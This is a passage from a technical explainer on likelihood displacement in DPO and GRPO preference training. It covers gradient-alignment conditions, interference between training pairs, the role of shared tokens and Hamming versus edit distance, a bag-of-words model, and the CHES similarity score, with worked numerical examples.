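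The rejected gradient tends to be longer when the rejected response has a low probability. As in SFT, the push on a token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, so improbable tokens have longer gradients. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits is $2(1-p)^2$, which is 0.5 at $p=0.5$ and 1.62 at $p=0.1$. DPO usually makes the rejected response less likely, so its gradient can outgrow the chosen one as training proceeds. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which the chosen log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected one fell throughout. That pattern fits this explanation, but other changes in the gradients could also produce it. The number of tokens also matters, because a response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. Yuan and colleagues note that a large difference in token count between the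 responses can make one gradient much longer than the other.

The condition also depends on which parameters training can change. Yuan and colleagues calculate the case where the two responses are different single tokens and the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens, including these two. Training changes only the token unembeddings and leaves the hidden embedding $h$ fixed. The inner product is then $-\lVert h\rVert^2/M$ and both squared lengths are $(M-1)\lVert h\rVert^2/M$, so the chosen response gains $C\lVert h\rVert^2$ whatever $M$ is. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a chosen single token never loses probability in this kind of model. But when they trained complete models on single-token pairs, the chosen token lost probability. Training a complete model also changes the hidden embedding, which adds entries to both gradients.

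### Measured gradients

Yuan and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and made one pass over the data with $\beta=0.1$. On held-out pairs, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities moved up and down together from step to step. Both fell over the whole DPO run, the rejected one by more. The rejected response's gradient was often longer than the chosen one's, which makes it more likely that both log-probabilities fall. They can also both rise, and one of the paper's plots for TL;DR shows them trending upwards. A rise in both would be a problem in safety training, where developers want the rejected response to become less likely.

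Yuan and colleagues tested the condition more directly in a smaller experiment. They trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. When each response was a single word, the cosine between the gradients soon became negative and stayed there, and the chosen response became more likely. When they added the same words after both labels, the cosine was positive and the chosen response became less likely. Adding more words strengthened both effects, because identical tokens in similar contexts have similar gradients.

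However, the gradient condition did not predict these falls. The rejected gradients were generally longer than the chosen ones, but not by enough to meet the condition. The chosen responses with added words lost probability when the formula predicted they would gain it. So the experiment supports a link between aligned gradients and displacement, but not the exact threshold.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose. Its error can be substantial for a large step. In the SFT example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the approximation predicts that a step of size 1 raises the target's log-probability by 1.02, but the actual gain is 0.81. For steps that act directly on the logits, the approximation always overestimates the resulting log-probability, because log-probabilities are concave functions of the logits. A small predicted gain could therefore be a loss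 in practice. In a real network, the parameters affect the logits in more complicated ways, so the error can go either way.

The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Many developers use Adam, which rescales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients. The step then no longer points along $g^+-g^-$, and ordinary inner products can give the wrong sign. Even with plain gradient descent, the condition covers only the next step. The gradients change during training, so predicting the outcome of a run would require measuring them repeatedly.

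### Why rejected responses fall faster

In many DPO runs the rejected response loses much more than the chosen one gains. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, look for the cause in the loss itself. Let $u^+$ and $u^-$ be the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, each divided by its probability under the reference model. The derivatives of the DPO loss are then

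$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial u^+}=-\frac{\beta\,(u^-)^\beta}{u^+\big((u^+)^\beta+(u^-)^\beta\big)},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial u^-}=\frac{\beta\,(u^-)^{\beta-1}}{(u^+)^\beta+(u^-)^\beta}$$

The ratio of the chosen derivative's size to the rejected one's is $u^-/u^+$, which starts at 1 and falls below 1 as the margin grows. If the chosen response's probability has doubled and the rejected response's has fallen to a fifth of its initial value, the ratio is 0.1, so the loss is ten times as sensitive to the rejected response. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad responses more readily than to produce good ones. They also argue that the starting point matters because the derivatives vary greatly with the two probabilities, which could explain why DPO works poorly after inadequate SFT.

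The asymmetry depends on the choice of variables. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) differentiates with respect to the raw probabilities and obtains the ratio $\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$. If the rejected response starts out ten times as likely as the chosen one, this ratio is 10, while Feng and colleagues' ratio is 1 for the same pair. The two derivatives are always equal in size when taken with respect to the log-probabilities. None of these ratios alone determines how far the responses move, because a training step changes the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. To first order, the rejected log-probability falls by more than the chosen one rises exactly when $g^-$ is longer than $g^+$.

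Feng and colleagues also treat the two probabilities as free variables. A gradient step then always raises the chosen response's probability, as it did when each response had its own logit, so their calculation can explain why that probability rises slowly but not why it falls. They add informally that the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one partly cancel when the two texts are nearly the same, which is closer to the effect the gradient condition describes. They did not test their account experimentally.

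### Interference between training pairs

Developers train on batches of pairs, and each pair's update also affects the responses in the others. To extend the first-order formula, let $g_i^+$ and $g_i^-$ be the gradients for pair $i$, and let $C_i$ be its step strength, divided by the number of pairs in the batch. The chosen response of pair $i$ then changes by about

$$C_i\big(\lVert g_i^+\rVert^2-\langle g_i^+,g_i^-\rangle\big)+\sum_{j\neq i}C_j\big(\langle g_i^+,g_j^+\rangle-\langle g_i^+,g_j^-\rangle\big)$$

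Another pair raises the chosen response's log-probability if that pair's chosen gradient is better aligned with $g_i^+$ than its rejected gradient is, and lowers it in the opposite case. Small effects can add up, so if a chosen response would gain 1 from its own pair but each of 100 other pairs lowers it by 0.02, it loses 1 overall. Effects from other pairs could also have contributed to the unexplained falls in the GPT-2 experiment, because the single-pair condition omits them.

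With several pairs, the three cases no longer cover every possibility. If $\Delta m_i$ is the change in the margin of pair $i$, a small step guarantees only that the weighted sum

$$\sum_i C_i\,\Delta m_i\approx\Big\lVert\sum_i C_i\,(g_i^+-g_i^-)\Big\rVert^2$$

is not negative. An individual margin can shrink while others grow, so a chosen response can become less likely while the rejected response in the same pair becomes more likely.

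Razin and colleagues analyse this interference for single-token responses, in a model where every prompt has its own freely trainable hidden embedding. Pairs then affect one another only through the token unembeddings. Consider a pair with prompt $x$ and chosen token $y^+$, and another pair with prompt $x'$, chosen token $z^+$ and rejected token $z^-$. The other pair changes $\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$ in proportion to $\alpha\,\langle h_x,h_{x'}\rangle$, where

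$$\alpha=\mathbb{1}[y^+=z^+]-\mathbb{1}[y^+=z^-]+\pi_\theta(z^-\mid x)-\pi_\theta(z^+\mid x)$$

and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the chosen token for $x$ is "Yes" and, given $x$, the model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "Yes", 0.20 to "No", 0.06 to "Maybe" and 0.01 to "Never". Another pair that prefers "Yes" to "No" has $\alpha=0.5$. One that prefers "No" to "Yes" has $\alpha=-0.5$, which is unsurprising, since the two pairs contradict each other when their prompts are similar.

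A pair with "Maybe" as the chosen response and "Never" as the rejected one has $\alpha=-0.05$, even though neither token is "Yes" or "No". Training on this pair changes the unembedding of "Maybe" so that the token scores higher after $x'$. If the hidden embeddings of the two prompts have a positive inner product, "Maybe" also scores higher after $x$ and takes some probability from "Yes". Razin and colleagues offer this analysis to explain why displacement gets worse with more training examples, as Tajwar and colleagues (2024) had observed. The analysis doesn't measure how much of the displacement in a real dataset comes from this mechanism.

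*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing a training step on one pair with a step on a whole dataset. According to its Theorem 2, a response gains probability if it wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the model predicts. A chosen response that occurs in only one pair has won all its comparisons, and the model's predicted share is always below 100%, so the response should always gain probability. A step on an isolated pair agreed with the theorem. The chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and most other responses barely changed, although one with a similar meaning to the chosen response also rose noticeably. After one step on the whole dataset, however, many chosen responses had become less likely.

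Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to semantic correlations between responses, which their theorem leaves out. The comparison is good evidence that other pairs can reverse an update that would have helped a chosen response. It doesn't show that similar meaning is responsible, since pairs can also interact through shared words, formatting or anything else that uses the same parameters. Razin and colleagues found displacement even when they trained on a single pair, so interference between pairs isn't necessary for it. The two results are compatible because Razin and colleagues trained for many steps, whereas Kim and colleagues took only one.

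### The same effect in group-relative reinforcement learning

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a similar effect in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method widely used to train reasoning. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question from the model being trained, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. They sampled eight responses to each math question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they made one update from the same starting model and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct responses became less likely on a significant portion of the questions. With two Qwen models, the correct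 responses to many questions became only slightly more likely.

When Deng and colleagues removed the updates against incorrect responses, the likelihood of correct responses rose far more, often several times as much on the worst-affected questions. This isolates the cause better than observing a DPO run, because the rest of the update stayed the same. But on some questions the likelihood of correct responses rose less without the negative updates, and removing these updates throughout training lowered the average performance of Qwen-Math-1.5B by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues call the effect lazy likelihood displacement. The term includes small gains in likelihood as well as losses, so it is broader than displacement in DPO.

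*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines the two most severely affected examples from a model trained to use a search engine. In one, the incorrect response differed from the correct one only in its final answer, "North Queensland" instead of "North Queensland Cowboys". In the other, the incorrect response was longer and less likely than the correct one. These examples resemble the two parts of the gradient condition: closely aligned gradients and a large gradient for the response that training pushes down. Because they are the most extreme examples, they don't show how common either situation is.

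## Hamming distance and the effect of shared tokens

According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues (2024) observed that DPO lowers the log-probability of the chosen response when the pairs in a dataset have a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes turn one response into the other. Razin and colleagues report the claim in terms of normalized edit distance, which accounts for response length. Pal and colleagues also proposed a modified loss, DPOP, to prevent this drop in log-probability.

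The claim is surprising because such pairs seem like ideal training data. If two solutions to a math problem differ in a single number, comparing them shows exactly where the rejected one goes wrong. But the solutions also share nearly all their tokens, and DPO pushes the probability of those tokens up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. The net effect depends on where the shared tokens appear, how likely they are, and how the model represents the text before them.

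### Two ways of counting differences

The Hamming distance between two token sequences of equal length is the number of positions where their tokens differ. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, and it also applies to sequences of different lengths. Dividing either distance by the length gives a normalized distance. Changing one token gives a normalized distance of 0.1 for a 10-token response and 0.001 for a 1,000-token response.

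If the responses differ by one replaced word, both distances are 1. An inserted word separates them, because it shifts everything that follows. In this illustration, each word counts as one token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | The | bus | leaves | at | nine | tomorrow | morning |
| Rejected | The | bus | now | leaves | at | nine | tomorrow |

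The edit distance is 2, since inserting "now" and deleting "morning" turns the chosen response into the rejected one. The Hamming distance is 5, because the tokens differ at every position from the third on. In a response of 100 tokens, the same two edits could produce a Hamming distance of 98. For sequences of equal length, the edit distance is never larger than the Hamming distance, because replacing every differing token turns one sequence into the other.

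Some developers deliberately create pairs with small edit distances. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains models to extract information from text and write it as JSON, a format made of labelled records. The chosen response is a correct output, and the rejected response is a copy with one plausible error. Replacing a label leaves most other tokens in place, so the Hamming and edit distances are both usually small. Deleting or adding a record also keeps the edit distance small, but it shifts all the later records and can make the Hamming distance large.

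### What a training step does at each position

The effect of shared tokens is easiest to derive for pairs that differ only by replaced tokens, so that both responses have the same length. Suppose that training changes only the token unembeddings and leaves the hidden embeddings fixed. At position $k$, let $p_k^+$ be the vector of next-token probabilities after the chosen prefix, which is the prompt and the chosen tokens so far. Let $h_k^+$ be the hidden embedding there, and let $p_k^-$ and $h_k^-$ be the same quantities after the rejected prefix. Write $e_z$ for the vector with a 1 at token $z$ and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to the unembedding matrix is then

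$$\big(e_{y_k^+}-p_k^+\big)\,\big(h_k^+\big)^{\!\top}$$

This is the same push on the tokens' scores as in SFT, and the hidden embedding determines in which contexts the scores change.

As a simplification, let all hidden embeddings have length 1 and let those at different positions be orthogonal, so that a push at one position has no effect at another. Write $\rho_k$ for the inner product of $h_k^+$ and $h_k^-$. By the first-order formula from the previous section, position $k$ changes the chosen response's log-probability by $C$ times

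$$\Delta_k=\big\lVert e_{y_k^+}-p_k^+\big\rVert^2-\rho_k\,\big\langle e_{y_k^+}-p_k^+,\;e_{y_k^-}-p_k^-\big\rangle$$

Before the first token where the two responses differ, they have the same prefix and the same next token. The upward and downward pushes are equal in size, so they cancel and $\Delta_k=0$.

At the first difference, the prefixes still match, so the model makes the same prediction in both responses. Only the target tokens differ, and the formula reduces to

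$$\Delta_k=1-p_k(y_k^+)+p_k(y_k^-)$$

This lies between 0 and 2, so the chosen token never loses probability here. The update raises the chosen token and lowers the rejected one in the same context, and the two effects reinforce each other. Yuan and colleagues obtain the same result in their Theorem 3, although the two probabilities are swapped in the main text's statement and correct in the proof.

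After the first difference, a shared token $y$ follows two different prefixes. DPO raises it after the chosen prefix with a strength of $1-p_k^+(y)$ and lowers it after the rejected prefix with a strength of $1-p_k^-(y)$. If the two hidden embeddings are nearly the same, both pushes act on the same weights in nearly the same direction. With $\rho_k$ close to 1, the result is

$$\Delta_k\approx\big\langle e_y-p_k^+,\;p_k^--p_k^+\big\rangle$$

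Suppose a shared token $y$ is more likely after the chosen prefix than after the rejected one. The upward push from the chosen response is then weaker than the downward push from the rejected response, because a likely token has less probability left to gain. As a result, the downward push can lower $y$'s probability in the chosen response too.

Yuan and colleagues prove this for two responses that differ in only one token, which is not the last. Following Pal and colleagues, they assume that at every later position, the shared token is at least as likely after the chosen prefix as after the rejected one, and every other token is no more likely. Under this assumption, no later shared token gains probability, and the total decrease grows with the length of the shared ending.

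The condition on the other tokens is strong for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the result can fail without it. Suppose there are three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 after the chosen prefix and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 after the rejected one. The first token is the shared one, and it is more likely after the chosen prefix. But $\Delta_k$ is −0.05 + 0.25 = +0.20, so the shared token gains probability. This happens because the main alternative after the chosen prefix is the second token, which the update from the rejected response does not raise.

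The theorem also treats the logits at each position as the quantities that training adjusts. Its proof combines the gradients after the chosen and rejected prefixes as if both prefixes had the same logits, yet it lets their probabilities differ. If the logits were the same, the probabilities would be too, and training would not change the probabilities of the shared tokens. If each prefix had its own logits, the gradient after the rejected prefix could not affect the chosen response, and the shared tokens in that response would become more likely.

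In a model with one output matrix, two hidden embeddings can be similar enough for nearly all of the downward push to carry over from one to the other, yet still produce very different predictions. For example, if the vocabulary has two tokens whose unembeddings differ by a vector of length 20, two unit embeddings can have a cosine of 0.996 even though one gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6.

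### An example with 100 tokens

This example shows how many differing tokens it takes to outweigh the shared ones. It uses a two-token vocabulary and treats $\rho_k$ as exactly 1. Wherever the responses differ, the chosen token has probability 0.6 and the rejected token 0.4, after either prefix. Every shared token after the first difference has probability 0.9 after the chosen prefix and 0.6 after the rejected one.

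At a differing position, the pushes on the two tokens' scores are (0.4, −0.4) for the chosen response and (−0.6, 0.6) for the rejected one. The squared length of the chosen push is 0.32 and the inner product of the two pushes is −0.48, so the position adds 0.32 + 0.48 = 0.80. At a later shared position, the pushes are (0.1, −0.1) for the chosen response and (0.4, −0.4) for the rejected one, so the position adds 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06.

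Now let the responses have 100 tokens and differ at the first position, so that every shared token comes after a difference. The table gives the changes in log-probability in units of $C$:

| Hamming distance | From differing tokens | From shared tokens | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.80 | −5.94 | −5.14 | −24.96 |
| 6 | +4.80 | −5.64 | −0.84 | −29.76 |
| 7 | +5.60 | −5.58 | +0.02 | −30.72 |
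| 50 | +40.00 | −3.00 | +37.00 | −72.00 |

The margin grows in every row, so the loss falls each time. But the chosen response becomes less likely at a Hamming distance of 6 or below and more likely at 7 or above. This threshold is about 7% of the response's length, so it increases for longer responses. With 1,000 tokens, the chosen response becomes less likely at a distance of 69 and more likely at 70. In this example, the normalized distance matters more than the raw count.

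The position of a difference also matters. A single differing token adds 0.80, so the chosen response becomes less likely only if at least 14 shared tokens follow it. In a 100-token response, the chosen response loses 0.04 if the difference is at position 86 and gains 0.02 if it is at position 87. The Hamming distance is 1 wherever the single difference falls, but the chosen response loses 5.14 when the first token differs and gains 0.80 when the last one does.

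### Conditions that must accompany a small distance

The fall in likelihood disappears if the differing token comes last, because no shared tokens follow it. It also disappears if we change either of the example's other assumptions.

Suppose the shared tokens are more likely after the rejected prefix, so the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 are reversed. Each later shared token adds 0.24 to the chosen response and 0.06 to the rejected one. With a single difference at the first position, the chosen response gains 24.56 and the rejected one gains 4.74. Both become more likely, which is the opposite of displacement. If the shared tokens are equally likely after both prefixes, they contribute nothing, and the chosen response gains 0.80 however long the shared ending is.

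Which of these cases applies may depend on how a developer made the pair. Suppose the model wrote a good response and the developer replaced one word with a mistake. Because the model generated the rest of the text after the correct word, that text has a higher log-probability on average after the correct word than after the mistake. (The average gap is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative.) In this case, DPO tends to lower the probability of the chosen response.

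Suppose the model wrote a flawed response and the developer corrected one word to make the chosen response. Because the model generated the remaining text after the mistake, that text tends to be more likely after the rejected prefix than after the corrected one, and the probabilities of both responses tend to rise. The two procedures can produce pairs with the same Hamming distance. This argument concerns averages over text the model wrote, so individual pairs can behave differently.

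Later shared tokens lose probability only if the hidden embeddings after the two prefixes are also related. If the embeddings are orthogonal, the downward push has no effect on the chosen response, and each later shared token adds 0.02 instead of subtracting 0.06. With a single difference at the first position, the chosen response then gains 2.78. With the example's probabilities, a later shared token loses probability whenever $\rho_k$ is above 0.25, so the embeddings don't have to be nearly identical.

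In their Theorem 3, Razin and colleagues prove a more general result about hidden embeddings, which applies to responses of any length and allows the embeddings to change during training. The likelihood of the chosen response falls faster when a weighted sum of inner products between chosen and rejected embeddings is large compared with a similar sum among the chosen response's own embeddings. The weights lie between −2 and 2 and, like the factors in $\Delta_k$, depend on the model's next-token probabilities.

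Under this mechanism, a small distance lowers the chosen response's probability if enough shared text follows the first difference, the shared tokens are more likely after the chosen prefix, and the two prefixes lead to similar hidden embeddings. Neither Hamming nor edit distance measures any of these conditions, which could be one reason edit distance predicted displacement poorly when Razin and colleagues tested it on ordinary preference data. Displacement also doesn't require a small distance, since they observed it with single-token responses, where the normalized distance is at its maximum.

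The size of the probability gap matters too. With two tokens and $\rho_k=1$, a later shared token changes by

$$\Delta_k=-2\,\big(1-p_k^+(y)\big)\big(p_k^+(y)-p_k^-(y)\big)$$

A shared token with probability 0.99 after the chosen prefix and 0.98 after the rejected one loses only 0.0002, so it would take 4,000 such tokens to cancel the gain of 0.80. A shared token whose probabilities are 0.5 and close to 0 loses 0.5. Much of the text in a long response is predictable from grammar and the immediate context, regardless of which word is at the differing position. The main losses should therefore come from the few shared tokens that depend strongly on that word, such as a later line of a calculation that repeats the corrected number.

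*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar concentration of losses. Its token-level analysis suggests that a significant part of displacement comes from outlier tokens that sharply reduce the likelihood of the response. This agrees with the formula but supports the mechanism only indirectly, because the outliers may not be shared tokens.

### Effects between positions

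The derivation assumed that hidden embeddings at different positions are orthogonal. In a real model they usually are not, so a gradient update from one position also changes the probabilities at others.

This affects the shared tokens before the first difference. They contribute nothing to the update, but the update can still change their probabilities. Yuan and colleagues examine this for responses that differ only at the last position, $L$. Their Corollary 2 states that the chosen token at position $L$ becomes more likely. But they note in the proof that the response as a whole may not. If $y^+_L$ and $y^-_L$ are the two final tokens, an earlier shared token $y_i$ changes the total by

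$$\langle h_i,h_L\rangle\Big[\big(\mathbb{1}[y_i=y_L^+]-p_i(y_L^+)\big)-\big(\mathbb{1}[y_i=y_L^-]-p_i(y_L^-)\big)\Big]$$

The change is negative, for example, when the earlier token is the same as the rejected final token and appears in a similar context. Suppose the rejected final token occurs four times in the shared text. Each time, it has a probability of 0.5, the chosen final token has a probability of 0.1, and the embedding's inner product with $h_L$ is 0.5. Each occurrence then subtracts 0.3, for a total of 1.2. If the two final tokens start out equally likely, the chosen final token adds 1, so the chosen response loses 0.2 overall, ignoring the rest of the shared text. Yuan and colleagues point out that such effects are more likely to outweigh the gain at the end when the prefix is longer. The effects can also be positive, and if they are large enough, both responses become more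 likely.

Effects between positions also matter when one response has an inserted word. In the bus example, "leaves at nine tomorrow" occurs in both responses but one position later in the rejected one. The two copies could not affect each other under the orthogonal simplification, but in a real model they can if the text before each copy leads to similar hidden embeddings. DPO can therefore still lower the probability of shared text that follows an inserted word. Edit distance is a better measure than Hamming distance here because it counts the shifted text as shared, while Hamming distance treats nearly all of it as different.

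### A model that only counts words

Fisch and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which all positions affect one another. Their bag-of-words model ignores word order and context. It has one logit $\theta_z$ for each token $z$ and draws every token of a response from the same distribution. If $c_z(y)$ is the number of times $z$ occurs in a response $y$ of $n$ tokens, then

$$\log\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_z c_z(y)\,\theta_z-n\log\sum_z e^{\theta_z}$$

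For two responses of equal length, the last term cancels in the margin, so each DPO step adds a positive multiple of $D=c(y^+)-c(y^-)$, the difference between the two responses' token counts, to the logits. If all the logits start at zero, they equal $\tau D$ throughout training, where $\tau$ increases with each step. Shared tokens cancel regardless of position. If two responses contain the same tokens in a different order, $D$ is zero and training on the pair doesn't change the logits, even if the Hamming distance is large.

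Proposition 2 concerns an upper bound on the probability of the chosen response:

$$\log\tilde\pi_\theta(y^+)=\sum_z c_z(y^+)\,\theta_z-n\max_z\theta_z$$

The bound never rises during training, and it falls if the chosen response contains any token whose entry in $D$ is below the largest one. The probability itself need not fall at every step, because the bound starts at 1, far above the initial probability, and can fall for some time before it forces the probability down.

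An illustration shows the difference. Let the chosen response be "the cat sat", the rejected one "the dog sat", and the vocabulary these four words. $D$ is then +1 for "cat", −1 for "dog" and 0 for the other two words. As $\tau$ grows, the probabilities change as follows:

| $\tau$ | Upper bound | "the cat sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.022 | 0.088 |
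| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0019 | 0.75 |

The chosen response becomes more likely until $\tau$ reaches $\log 2$, about 0.69, and less likely after that. In other cases, its likelihood falls from the start. For example, if the chosen response is "no no yes" and the rejected one is "no no no", the first step lowers the logit of "no", which makes up two thirds of the chosen response.

Proposition 3 identifies where the probability goes. Let $\hat y$ be the response that repeats, $n$ times, a token with the largest entry in $D$, such as "cat cat cat". The proposition refers to probabilities, but the proof establishes the result for log-probabilities:

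$$\log\pi_\theta(y^+)-\log\pi_\theta(\hat y)=\tau k,\qquad k=\sum_z c_z(y^+)\,D_z-n\max_z D_z\le 0$$

In the cat example, $k$ is 1 − 3 = −2, so the chosen response becomes less likely relative to "cat cat cat" throughout training, even while its own probability is rising.

Fisch and colleagues conclude that the chosen response degrades faster when the two responses are similar. In a simple case, the chosen response consists of $n$ different words, and the rejected one replaces $d$ of them with $d$ new words. Then $k=-(n-d)$, minus the number of shared words. The margin grows by $2d\tau$, so a pair with few differences also needs a larger $\tau$ for the same increase. If the responses have 100 words and the margin has grown by 10, the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen relative to that of $\hat y$ by 495 if one word differs, and by 5 if 50 words differ.

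Fisch and colleagues point out that this creates a problem for early stopping. If a dataset contains both similar and more distinct pairs, stopping early enough to protect the similar ones leaves the model undertrained on the others.

In the bag-of-words model, "the" and "sat" become less likely because they compete with "cat" in the single distribution that the model uses at every position. This differs from the position-by-position derivation, because here DPO does not push the shared words in either direction. Their loss of probability does not depend on whether they come before or after the differing word, or on whether they fit one prefix better. A language model computes a new distribution for every context, so it has this problem only to the extent that different positions have similar hidden embeddings. The bag-of-words result is therefore better read as a warning about shared parameters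 than as a prediction of how fast a language model will degrade.

### Experiments with added words

In the GPT-2 experiment from the previous section, Yuan and colleagues varied the number of words shared by the chosen and rejected responses while keeping the difference between them the same. The responses consisted of the label alone ("Positive" or "Negative") in one dataset, the label and "sentiment" in a second, and the label and "sentiment based on my judgement" in a third.

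If each label is one token, the Hamming distance is 1 in all three datasets. The normalized distance, counted in words, falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/6. The unnormalized distance therefore cannot explain why the chosen response's probability rose when no words were added, fell when some were, and fell further when more were, but the length of the shared ending can.

Yuan and colleagues also compared gradients token by token, using a format with shared words on both sides of the label: "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement." The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while those for identical tokens had much higher cosine similarities, some close to 1. This matches the derivation, which predicts that differing tokens help to separate the two responses while shared tokens push their probabilities in the same direction. They conclude that a loss should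 contrast only the tokens that matter for the preference.

However, the cause of the fall is less certain than the match suggests. Yuan and colleagues measured the log-probability of whole responses, so the results don't show whether the added words or the labels lost probability. They also ran SFT before DPO. If SFT taught the model the fixed wording, the added words were nearly certain after either label, and the first-order formula would predict almost no loss from them. A cosine close to 1 doesn't settle the question, because it ignores gradient length, and nearly certain tokens have very short gradients. Their near-certainty might also help explain why the gradient condition did not predict the falls. A nearly certain token can lose much more probability than it can gain, so the curvature that a first-order formula ignores can determine whether the probability rises or falls.

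### Pairs built to differ in a few tokens

Fodeh and colleagues give a practical example with JSON outputs. Their correct and incorrect outputs often share most of their brackets, field names and formatting, and differ in a few tokens that determine whether the output is right. They built 60% of the pairs from the kinds of errors that their fine-tuned model made on held-out examples, and experts supplied the other 40%. They argue that DPO handles such pairs badly in two ways. It spreads the update over formatting tokens that don't matter, which they call gradient dilution. It can also lower the probability of correct tokens that the model is unsure about, even as the margin grows, which they call preferred-token erosion.

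The position-by-position derivation shows that both effects are limited. Formatting tokens before the first difference between the responses cancel exactly, so they cannot dilute the update. Formatting tokens after it don't cancel, but a model that has learned the format through SFT predicts most of them with near certainty after either prefix, so they add little to the update. Dilution should therefore be worst when the later tokens are hard to predict, such as the labels of other records.

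At the first position where the responses differ, $\Delta_k$ is never negative, so that position's own effect cannot make the correct token less likely. At later differing positions, it can. Suppose a label has two tokens and the responses differ in both. For the second token, after the chosen prefix, the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and a third token, found in neither response, the remaining 0.1. After the rejected prefix, it gives that third token a probability of nearly 1. Pushing down the rejected token then strongly raises the third token. With $\rho_k=1$, $\Delta_k$ for the correct token is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08. Effects between positions and interference from other pairs can also make a correct token less likely.

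The DPO loss gives every token's log-ratio the same weight, whether or not that token made the response worse. *GAW-PO* (2026) makes this point about rejected responses and reduces the weight of tokens whose penalty appears to interfere with preferred behaviour. The derivation suggests that, in a pair with one early mistake, these would mostly be correct tokens after the mistake. Both responses continue in the same way there, so penalizing these tokens in the rejected response can also lower their probability in the chosen one.

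## Similarity inside the model: the CHES score and edit distance compared

Two responses can share almost no words and still produce similar hidden embeddings. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this isn't something I'll discuss" are both refusals, but they are almost entirely different by edit distance. In other pairs, changing a single word, such as "safe" to "unsafe", can alter how the model represents the rest of the text. In the position-by-position derivation, a later shared token lost probability only if the two prefixes before it had related hidden embeddings, so token overlap measures the cause only indirectly. Razin and colleagues propose a more direct measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which they derive from their theorem on responses of any length.

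### The theorem behind the score

Theorem 3 describes training on a single pair with DPO or another loss that depends only on the margin, such as IPO. It models training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The formal version assumes that the two responses begin with different tokens, but Razin and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend the result to responses that share an opening.

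The strongest assumption is the unconstrained features model, which treats every hidden embedding as a separate parameter that training can change freely. A real network computes all its hidden embeddings with the same weights, so it can't change one without affecting others. In the simplified model, different contexts affect each other only through the matrix of token unembeddings. For a whole response, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that matrix is a sum over positions:

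$$\sum_k\big(e_{y_k}-p_k\big)\,h_k^{\top}$$

As before, $e_{y_k}-p_k$ is the push on the token scores at position $k$, and $h_k$ is the hidden embedding there. The inner product of two such terms is the inner product of the pushes times the inner product of the embeddings. The chosen response's log-probability therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)=c\,\Big[\,U+\sum_{k,j}\alpha^{+}_{kj}\,\langle h^+_k,h^+_j\rangle-\sum_{k,j}\alpha^{-}_{kj}\,\langle h^+_k,h^-_j\rangle\Big]$$

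where

$$\alpha^{+}_{kj}=\big\langle e_{y^+_k}-p^+_k,\;e_{y^+_j}-p^+_j\big\rangle,\qquad \alpha^{-}_{kj}=\big\langle e_{y^+_k}-p^+_k,\;e_{y^-_j}-p^-_j\big\rangle$$

The factor $c$ is positive. The first sum compares the chosen response's embeddings with one another, and the second compares them with the rejected response's embeddings. If the coefficients are positive, similarity within the chosen response raises its log-probability, and similarity between the two responses lowers it. This is the earlier gradient condition restricted to the unembedding matrix, because the first sum is the squared length of the chosen gradient and the second is the inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients.

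The term $U$ covers the effect of changing the hidden embeddings themselves. After the first token, the chosen and rejected responses share no context, so those positions can only add to $U$. At the first token, both responses follow the same prompt, and competition between them can reduce $U$. The single-token theorems in the next section describe how the size of this reduction depends on the token unembeddings.

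The position-by-position derivation kept only the terms with $k=j$. Theorem 3 includes every combination of positions, so it still accounts for similar text that an inserted word has shifted to different positions. But it gives only the rate of change at one moment, which Razin and colleagues list as a limitation.

### From the theorem to the CHES score

For two responses of 300 tokens, the second sum alone has 90,000 terms, each with its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues simplify the expression by dropping $U$ and setting every coefficient to one. The double sums then factor into inner products of two vectors, $H^+=\sum_k h^+_k$ and $H^-=\sum_k h^-_k$, the summed hidden embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. Reversing the sign, so that a higher score means a worse expected fall, gives

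$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

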